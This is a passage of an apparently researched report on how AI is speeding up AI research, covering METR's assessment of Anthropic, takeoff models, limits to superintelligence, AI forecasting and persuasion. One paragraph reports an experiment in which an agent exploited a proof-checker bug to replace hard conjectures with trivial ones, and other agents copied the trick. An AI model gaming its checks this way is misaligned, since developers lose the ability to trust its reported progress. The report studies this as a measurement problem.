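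They conclude that the acceleration isn't yet self-sustaining, although the feedback appears to be getting stronger. The gain from the newest models may be larger than the average since early 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that AI had become much more valuable to its researchers.

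The conclusion also depends on r. If software improves tenfold a year and research effort only triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so the estimated gain of 9% would be enough. The available data therefore can't rule out an explosion with much confidence, but they don't show that one has begun, because both the 9% and the tenfold rate may be too high.

Chan and colleagues accept that AI hasn't yet raised research productivity enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, but think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. They worry more about being unprepared than about getting the date exactly right. In their view, an explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, but AI could also advance faster than governments and companies could respond. People could lose control of AI they no longer understood, and a state or company with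 a small lead could gain far more power than its rivals.

They want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their software is improving and how they divide spending between people and compute. These figures would make estimates like Cunningham and colleagues' much more reliable. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which summarises the paper, also lists a limit on how fast AI capabilities may grow as a possible measure. The paper acknowledges that such powers could delay useful progress or help a government favour one company.

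### From a human-level researcher to ASI

Even if every premise holds, an AI that matches the best human researchers won't immediately become ASI. It would start with the same problems as its human colleagues and would still have to run experiments and train new models. Its main advantage would be numbers. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers, but Chan and colleagues estimate that a single one has enough compute today to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if the AIs cost about as much to run as current systems.

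If the research workforce grew 1,000-fold and L were 0.4, progress would be about 16 times as fast, so research that would have taken people ten years would take seven or eight months. With L at 0.6, progress would be about 63 times as fast, and the same research would take about two months. Both calculations leave out any shortage of compute for experiments, so the real speed-up would probably be smaller.

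Davidson and Houlden's model includes such an initial jump, assuming that full automation would immediately make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast. If progress initially became eight times as fast, five doublings of software would take 3.3 months if r was 1.2 and 4.3 months if it was 0.8, compared with two and a half years without any acceleration. Progress would therefore be fast in the first few months in either case, and r would matter more later.

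Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Three extra years of progress might not be enough to reach ASI. A tenfold gain in effective compute corresponds to about 15 points on the Epoch index, slightly less than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and neither model is close to ASI.

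Researchers call the period between human-level AI and ASI the takeoff. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He argues that the speed of a takeoff depends on how much effort goes into improving the AI, divided by how hard the AI is to improve. A takeoff that lasts only days would require a large jump in effort and improvements that need almost no new experiments or training. Experiments and training take time, so a takeoff that fast seems very unlikely with current methods.

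Slow-takeoff models assume that AI takes over research gradually. Under the bottleneck formula, making 90% of the work ten times faster speeds up research 5.3 times, so making the last 10% ten times faster as well less than doubles the pace. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A takeoff can therefore be slow by his definition and still transform the world within a decade. It may also begin earlier than a fast one, because AI has large effects before it reaches human level.

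*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes two ways better software can move this process forward. It lets the same chips do more AI research, and it reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The first isn't enough for an explosion if the tasks depend on each other. By the bottleneck formula, a human share of 5% limits the speed-up to 20 times, and halving that share raises the limit to 40 times. The fastest takeoff scenarios therefore assume that the human share quickly falls to zero, while slower ones assume that some tasks remain difficult to automate. This model doesn't include shortages of compute for experiments or training, which could slow both kinds of takeoff.

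To lead to ASI, faster progress also has to be in the right abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, and broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could become superhuman at making training more efficient, and at mathematics and programming, but still not be ASI because it was worse than people at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty.

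Narrow progress could still lead to broad progress. An AI researcher might discover an algorithm that lets a model learn from a few examples and keep updating itself on the job, which current models do badly. A model that did this well might learn to run a hospital in roughly the way people learn to, though it would still need to spend time in one.

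## What is known about AI's effect on AI research so far

AI companies publish many figures about how much of their own research AI does, but few of these measure how much faster AI is improving as a result. The most thorough outside attempt to measure this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to, and that AI probably causes most of the increase.

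### What METR had access to

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its summary of the data. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how much its training methods had improved, and figures on compute, staff numbers and spending on agents. It also shared surveys in which each team estimated how much AI helped. METR interviewed about 15 key Anthropic employees. Anthropic refused a few requests for data it considered too sensitive.

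The unreleased models matter because a company can use a model for research months before the public sees it. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from scores and records and didn't ask to try these models itself.

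### How METR reached its estimate

METR's main calculation compares how fast scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, rose before and after October 2025. METR found that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, so Anthropic made almost two years' worth of its earlier progress in a single year.

The result depends partly on unreleased models. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in the system card (the technical report that comes with a model) for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models.

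The estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The choice of difficulty scale adds further uncertainty. Benchmark results show that one test is harder than another, but measuring how much harder requires an assumption, and a scale that spreads out the hardest tests makes recent gains look larger. Under other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these versions fit the data about equally well.

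METR therefore considered all the evidence, not just the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and the team was less sure about broader work.

The estimate could be too high if Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, which METR lists among the main limitations. If the company's normal pace would have been 20% faster than its actual pace in the earlier period, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. It could also be too high because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, the kind on which AI has improved most. But the estimate could be too low, since some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index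 has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR is confident that Anthropic didn't achieve this acceleration by increasing its training compute faster than before. It estimates that AI causes "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration, but calls this subjective estimate very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when progress first sped up.

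Anthropic's staff disagree about how much AI has contributed to the speed-up in research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

Progress can also accelerate because of a new method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, and attributes it to reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. So if progress accelerates while researchers are using more AI, something else could be the cause.

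Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI. It may not conflict with METR's, because METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute. Anthropic could have spent more on researchers, experiments or agents, and spending on agents is one way AI speeds up research.

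METR's result is somewhat more credible because its own team hadn't expected it. The team had reasoned that a large acceleration would be surprising, because AI research has diminishing returns and depends on growth in compute. Others had also expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Todd thought in the spring, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much.

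METR also looked for obstacles that could stop the acceleration, such as a shortage of compute for experiments. It found no evidence of a significant one over the next 12 months. However, its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as more data came in, and it isn't confident in its conclusion.

### The missing evidence

Readers can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible obstacles. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

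Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a reasonable concern if faster progress is dangerous, but it lets the company with the most to gain or lose decide what the public learns. Naam calls the redactions "irresponsible" and notes that OpenAI has published much more detailed data about its agents.

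Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the question. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. McCandlish promised a separate report with Anthropic's analysis, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### From a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.7

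The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario, uses METR's report to estimate that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

METR's two numbers give roughly this result if the causes of the acceleration multiply each other. An 80% share of a doubling is then a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, and the other causes contribute the remaining factor of 2^0.2, or 1.15. Adding 80% of the extra speed to the old speed gives a similar figure, 1.8.

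AI's own contribution is therefore uncertain too. If AI's share is 80%, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies a contribution by a factor of about 1.2 to 2.4. If AI caused only half of a twofold acceleration, its contribution would be about 1.4.

Making overall AI progress 1.7 times as fast requires much more than a 1.7-fold gain in researchers' output, as Lifland and colleagues stress. Suppose half of past progress came from growing compute, which AI doesn't speed up, and the other half from better software. Software progress would then have to be 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. If each doubling of research effort makes software progress only 1.5 times as fast, AI would have to raise that effort more than fourfold.

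Lifland and colleagues hadn't expected a speed-up of this size so soon. Less than three months earlier, the chance of it happening by November 2026 was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They have since moved their forecasts earlier, mainly because of METR's report.

### Anthropic's estimates of its own speed-up

Anthropic has published several estimates of its own, and they are close to METR's:

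| Source | Speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | "Not yet by a factor of 2" | The company's overall judgement |
| METR's calculation from the private version of that report | 1.97 | One leading indicator |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5 | Anthropic's estimate |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 | AECI, without the newest internal models |
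| METR, November 2026 | About 1.9 | AECI, with the newest internal models |

The August report is about how much AI speeds up research, while the AECI figures measure the total acceleration from all causes.

Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the August report than it was in public. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the real figure could plausibly be above 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", since the gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty.

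The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has thresholds for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

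### Code, tasks led by Claude and staff surveys

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Claude's share would be 80% even if Anthropic's programmers had kept writing as much code as before, say 100 lines a day, and Claude had added 400. The share also doesn't measure whether the extra code was worth writing.

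In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how automated its AI research and development is, including work other than programming. At one of the highest levels of automation, Claude leads the work while people supervise. That level accounted for 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. This measure is more relevant to the argument for recursive self-improvement than measures of programming alone, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. A model that sees only the written record of a project could easily miss that the main idea came from an unrecorded conversation.

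The highest estimates come from Anthropic's staff. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. METR considers such polls very weak evidence. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI was making them faster when it was slowing them down.

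METR (2026) had already criticised a more formal survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, objecting that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic used the survey as evidence that Claude couldn't yet automate research, so weak surveys can lead people to underestimate what AI can do as well as overestimate it.

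Even if the 12-fold figure were accurate, the company's overall speed-up could be much smaller. By the bottleneck formula, if AI made 45% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, research as a whole would go 1.7 times as fast.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. People still had to step in on more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security.

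Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra reaches the "high" level for AI self-improvement if it helps each researcher about as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with what researchers could do in 2024. The next level, "critical", requires fully automated research. One sign of it would be if, for several months, improvements as large as a new generation of models took a fifth of the time they took in 2024. OpenAI can therefore rate a model "high" based on how useful it is as an assistant, without showing that the company's progress has sped up.

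Google says that AI generates half of its new code, while Anthropic's figure is 80%. Comparing the two means little, because the companies may count differently and Google has a lot of old code that is harder for AI to change. When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon around the start of October, it published data on how often its agents succeed at internal tasks of different lengths.

### Naam's case against the forecasts

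Naam uses Google's data and similar data from OpenAI to argue that AI is much less useful for real research than its benchmark scores suggest. In September, OpenAI published its monthly success rates for January to July, and in November it published a longer and more detailed series. From the two companies' data, Naam estimates 80% horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are at least 33 times as long, and he says the original AI 2027 scenario was off by a factor of over 100.

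Part of the gap may come from Naam's method. His estimates for the newest models are inferred from benchmark scores, not measured directly. They assume that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch index, a rule of thumb drawn from older models that METR had tested.

The size of this gap also matters less than how fast it is growing. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the real task length doubled every four months, agents would reach the benchmark-based figure in about 20 months. Naam accepts that exponential growth quickly makes up for such gaps. His more important claim is that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario predicts. If that continues, the forecasts will be further off each year.

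But the mix of tasks may have changed over those four months. When agents improve, researchers probably give them vaguer and harder tasks. Suppose that in June they hand over only clear half-hour tasks, and the agent succeeds at 70% of them. By October the agent can do 90% of those, so people also give it vague half-hour tasks, and it succeeds at half of them. If it gets equal numbers of each, its overall success rate is still 70%, although the agent is much better. OpenAI could check for this by testing its newest agents on a fixed sample of tasks from June.

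Naam's figures and METR's estimate can both be right, because Naam measures how long a task an agent can do reliably on its own, while METR estimates how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which it found happens mainly by assisting people. Researchers who hand over twenty short jobs a day could get much more done even if no agent could be trusted with a week-long project. METR also concluded that AI working without people couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

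If agents stay unreliable on long tasks, people will have to keep choosing and checking the work, which limits how much agents can speed up research. But METR's staff interviews contain some early signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. If so, Naam's task lengths should start to rise quickly.

### An independent test with two research papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested autonomous research by giving agents real research questions and asking experts to judge the results. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The questions came from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, so the models couldn't have learned the answers in training.

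The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. In METR's own tests, models were likewise better at coding than at designing useful new experiments.

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and authors may favour their own way of answering a question. Both models are also older than those Anthropic and OpenAI were using by November. Still, if a laboratory had run these two projects, AI would have written all the code, but the laboratory would have had no paper to publish. A company's figures could therefore be impressive even if its agents did little original research.

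### Why code, tasks and speed can't be compared directly

The share of code that AI writes, the share of tasks it leads and the speed of progress can each rise without the others rising.

Suppose a laboratory spends 30% of its time writing code, 30% choosing experiments and interpreting the results, and 40% waiting for experiments to finish. If AI takes over 80% of the coding and does that part ten times faster, coding takes 28% of its former time. The laboratory as a whole becomes only 1.28 times as fast, because the other work takes as long as before. Someone who saw only the 80% figure might expect a much larger gain.

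If AI starts to lead a quarter of the laboratory's projects, the effect on the pace of progress depends on which projects it leads. Maintaining old data tools would hardly change the pace, but progress could speed up a great deal if even one AI-led project halved the computation needed for training. The share of projects led by AI would be the same in both cases.

Progress can also speed up for reasons that neither share measures, such as hiring or a good idea from a person. And it can stay at the same pace while both shares rise, if new ideas get harder to find as quickly as AI gets better at helping. That is why the share of Anthropic's work led by Claude could rise from less than 1% to 26% in six months without the company's progress speeding up by a similar factor.

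### What would settle the size of the effect

The most useful step would be for OpenAI and Google to allow the same kind of assessment, which would help test whether Anthropic sped up mainly because it was catching up with the leaders. If all three sped up at about the same time, that explanation would be much less likely, because catching up wouldn't account for the acceleration at companies that were already in front.

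Companies could also publish their internal models' benchmark scores, along with the date staff began using each model and the compute used to train it. Delaying publication by six months or a year would reduce the risk of helping competitors. The scores should cover tasks that are hard to grade automatically, even if human graders make that expensive, because otherwise nobody could tell whether AI was improving equally fast at work that requires judgement.

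It would take an experiment to find out how much of the acceleration AI causes. Researchers would probably refuse to work without AI, as many developers did in METR's second trial, but a company could give its newest internal model to a randomly chosen half of its teams a month before the rest. It could then compare how many of each group's improvements also worked in a larger training run. This would measure only the new model's advantage over the previous one, and would underestimate it if the teams shared their discoveries. But several such experiments in a row would show whether each new model helped researchers more than the last.

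People outside the companies can watch the price of compute. Todd points out that if algorithms improve quickly while the supply of chips grows slowly, each chip can do more valuable work, so the price of using one should rise. He saw possible signs of this in spring 2026. But prices also rise when more customers start using AI, so price data alone isn't enough to determine how much AI is speeding up research.

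## How far beyond human ability AI could go

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but this doesn't show where the improvement will stop. AI could pass human level quickly and stop improving soon afterwards, or take a century to reach it and keep improving for another. How far AI could go depends on whether human level is a natural limit and, if it isn't, on what would limit AI beyond that level.

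### Why human level may not be a ceiling

The human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull that can pass through the birth canal. A data centre has neither restriction. Chess and Go programs passed the best human players and kept improving. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AIs working together. They list six advantages of digital systems over brains, all of which grow as computers get better:

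| Advantage | Example | Does it hold for today's models? |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds | Yes, for text |
| Processing speed | Thinking faster, or along many lines at once | Yes, but the gains soon shrink |
| Memory | Memorising large parts of the internet | Yes, though the context window limits long jobs |
| Change of hardware | Moving to a faster computer | Yes, at least between jobs |
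| Exact copying | Starting a thousand identical experts | Yes |
| Shared experience | Every copy learns what one copy has learned | Only partly |

Sharing experience between copies of an AI could make the biggest difference if developers solved continual learning, or learning on the job. Training already combines experience, because thousands of chips process different examples and the system averages the resulting changes to the parameters. After release, if one copy finds a better way to fill in a tax form, the others don't learn it unless someone passes the method on. With continual learning, a million copies could gather and share a million days of experience in a day.

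Some of that experience would be less useful second-hand. A hospital record may show that a doctor chose an unusual drug but leave out the patient's remark that led her to choose it. A model that learned from the record could choose the same drug in the wrong cases.

Genewein and colleagues also cite Neil Lawrence's argument that slow communication has helped people. Because humans can take in and pass on so little, they had to develop compact ideas, such as "force" or "debt", that summarise a great deal. A machine that can take in everything may not need such ideas and may never form them. Today's models have learned many of them from human text, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

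### What a decade of growing compute could bring

The advantages of digital systems increase with computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year. If that rate held for ten years, effective compute would increase by a factor of 10 billion. People could then run 10 billion copies of an AI for every copy they can run today, which is more copies than there are humans.

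That estimate partly relies on spending growing 2.5 times a year, which can't last a decade. Spending would grow about 9,500 times, taking an industry from $100 billion a year to about $950 trillion, several times the output of the world economy. If spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by about a million over the decade, at the cautious rate of four times a year.

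Ten billion times as much compute wouldn't make AI 10 billion times as capable. A chess player typically has about 30 legal moves. A program that examined every continuation would need 30 times as much computation for each extra move it looked ahead, so 10 billion times the compute would let it search fewer than seven moves further, counting White's and Black's moves separately. Modern chess programs are strong because they skip most continuations. Genewein and colleagues argue that breakthroughs come mainly from such improvements in how a program searches.

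Language models have improved more steadily with compute. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points. If effective compute grew tenfold every year for ten years and this pattern held, models would gain about 150 points, more than nine times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody knows whether the pattern would hold so far beyond today's tests, or what a model with 150 more points could do.

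### New methods and large groups

Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the current approach isn't enough even for human-level AI. Researchers are trying to extend it with continual learning, much longer working memory and more reliable planning. More radical changes, such as chips that work like neurons, might greatly reduce the data or energy that AI needs. Past trends are little help in predicting methods that nobody has invented, so this route makes forecasts more uncertain.

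ASI could also come from many AIs working together, even if none were much cleverer than a person. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by MacAskill and Moorhouse that the number of AIs people can run could grow about 25-fold a year. Millions of human-level AIs could organise themselves into companies or markets and communicate much faster than people do. An AI chief executive could talk to each of 100,000 employees individually, so the company might need fewer layers of managers.

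Larger groups don't always perform better, however. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares teams of AI forecasting programs, or bots, with ten professional forecasters. A team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored about 12 points below them. Human groups do well partly because their members have different skills. Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear how much near-identical models can gain by working together.

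### Limits from physics and mathematics

Physical law limits what any ASI could do, but the limits are very high. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. Today's AI chips use roughly 10⁻¹² joules per arithmetic operation, several hundred million times as much. Each operation erases many bits, so the real room for improvement is smaller but still large. The speed of light also limits an AI by delaying communication between its distant parts, but light travels over two million times as fast as the fastest nerve signals.

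Some problems are too large for any feasible computer. Chess has around 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, and a machine that checked a billion billion of them per second would need about a billion times the age of the universe to check them all. Genewein and colleagues conclude that an ASI won't be able to play provably perfect chess. This hardly matters in practice, since programs that use shortcuts already beat every human. Logic also sets limits. For example, no program can work out whether each possible program will ever stop running, although it can do so for many of them.

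People can also easily mistake a hard problem for an impossible one. RSA, a widely used encryption method, is safe only if nobody can quickly factor numbers of more than 600 digits, and no one has proved that this can't be done. thezvi reports that in early December 2026 the U.S. government and companies including Google and OpenAI urged a rapid move to newer encryption after recent advances in cryptography. It wasn't yet clear how serious the advances were.

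Chaos also limits how far ahead an ASI could predict. In a system where small errors double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times as precisely extends a useful forecast by only ten days. Weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. An ASI therefore couldn't predict whether it would rain in Paris on a particular afternoon next year. It could still design better flood defences, which don't depend on such a forecast.

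### Obstacles that may only cause delay

The need for physical experiments mostly slows progress. Directly testing whether a drug taken at 40 prevents dementia at 70 takes 30 years. An ASI might find an early sign in the blood that predicts the result, but people would still have to confirm that the sign was reliable. The need to build things also mostly slows progress, although some designs are physically impossible no matter how much time the builder has.

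In fields where software can check the results, a shortage of training data will probably only delay progress. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman level at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, which worked because the rules determine who wins. Without such a check, repeatedly training a model on its own output can make it worse. In fields such as history, where nobody can rerun the past, the shortage could come closer to limiting how capable AI becomes.

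Genewein and colleagues discuss several other obstacles and ways around them, which suggest how lasting each one would be:

| Obstacle | What could overcome it | Cap or delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Money, chips or energy run short | Income from AI and more efficient systems | Mostly a delay, since efficiency can keep improving |
| Research gets harder | Many more AI researchers | A delay, unless useful ideas run out |
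| Today's neural networks aren't enough | New methods | A delay of unknown length |
| Governments or companies slow AI down | Competition between countries and companies | Either, depending on how long the restrictions last |

The "abstraction barrier" is harder to judge. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, hypothesizes that current models may be unable to form fundamentally new concepts from raw observations, because they learn mostly from concepts that people have already formed. Genewein and colleagues think that a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton, would be very unlikely to work out general relativity.

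The comparison is somewhat unfair, because humans needed more than two centuries of new mathematics and measurements to get from Newton to Einstein. Demis Hassabis has suggested a fairer test, in which an AI has to come up with general relativity using only the information Einstein had. Even if the barrier exists, it may limit only individual AIs trained mainly on human text. A large group of them could still outperform people, and AIs that ran their own experiments might form new concepts as scientists do.

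Evaluation could also become a problem, because it is difficult to tell whether a system's answers are getting better once the system surpasses the people judging it. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, while some tried to report it. A developer who looked only at the number of accepted proofs would have seen what looked like rapid progress. This problem could cap AI's ability in fields where nobody can find a reliable test, but better tests should solve it elsewhere.

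### Forecasting

Part of the future is unknowable, so even the best forecasters may have little room to improve. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose all the available evidence supports a 70% chance. A forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.21, and one who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22. On such a question, an ASI could do much better than a good human forecaster only by finding new evidence.

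By July 2026, several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters (people with outstanding records at prediction) on the ForecastBench benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

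Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts dated from July 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute also lists the age of the forecasts as a weakness. Good Judgment adds that AIs may just copy market prices. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no forecaster on ForecastBench with enough results to test, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, had reliably beaten the prices it was given. The prices may already be close to the best possible forecast, or the benchmark may have too few questions to show a small advantage.

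Live contests avoid the problem of old human forecasts. They are also better evidence than tests on past events. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the outcome can leak into the model in such tests. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. But the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters.

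Metaculus also runs contests between AI bots and its professional forecasters. The professionals' lead over the bot team fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. The summer lead was far too small to be statistically significant, although four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could overtake the professionals by mid-2027, which now looks reasonable or even cautious.

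AI's advantage in cost is much clearer. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the company FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a Telling the Future article whose writer works with the forecasting company Preseen, describes speed and capacity for research as AI's main strengths. For example, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question.

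These results mostly concern events a few months away. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says AI has not yet been shown to be able to forecast events decades ahead or the effects of a policy. Forecasters also have a poor record on AI itself. In summer 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, such as the Riemann Hypothesis, that year. On short-term questions, AI is now roughly as accurate as the best people, but there is no good evidence that it is far more accurate.

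### Persuasion

AI has a clearer lead over people in persuasion, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI. The shifts below are relative to a chat about an unrelated topic:

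| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This coaching narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The highest of 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was 9.9 points.

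Most of AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

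In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by about 21p, and professional canvassers increased it by about 7p. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity, but they probably had less practice at doing it by text.

This is strong evidence that AI can surpass human experts at persuasion, which people have practised for thousands of years, but weak evidence that AI could persuade anyone of anything. Fewer than half (48%) of the people who initially opposed the position supported it after talking to AI. When participants answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The experiments also did not test conversations between friends or in person, where trust may matter more than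 the number of claims.

### What could "1,000 times smarter" mean?

No existing measure supports the claim, which people sometimes make, that superintelligence would be 1,000 times smarter than a human. IQ scores only rank people against each other. A score of 100 is average and about one person in 30,000 reaches 160, so an IQ of 100,000 would be meaningless. Ratios between scores on the Epoch index are also meaningless, because its zero point is arbitrary. If Epoch AI added 1,000 points to every model's score, the ratios would change even though the gaps between models stayed the same.

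METR's time horizons do have a true zero, so they can be compared as ratios. The 50% horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is 180 times as long. But this ratio compares task lengths, and a task that takes a person twice as long isn't necessarily twice as hard.

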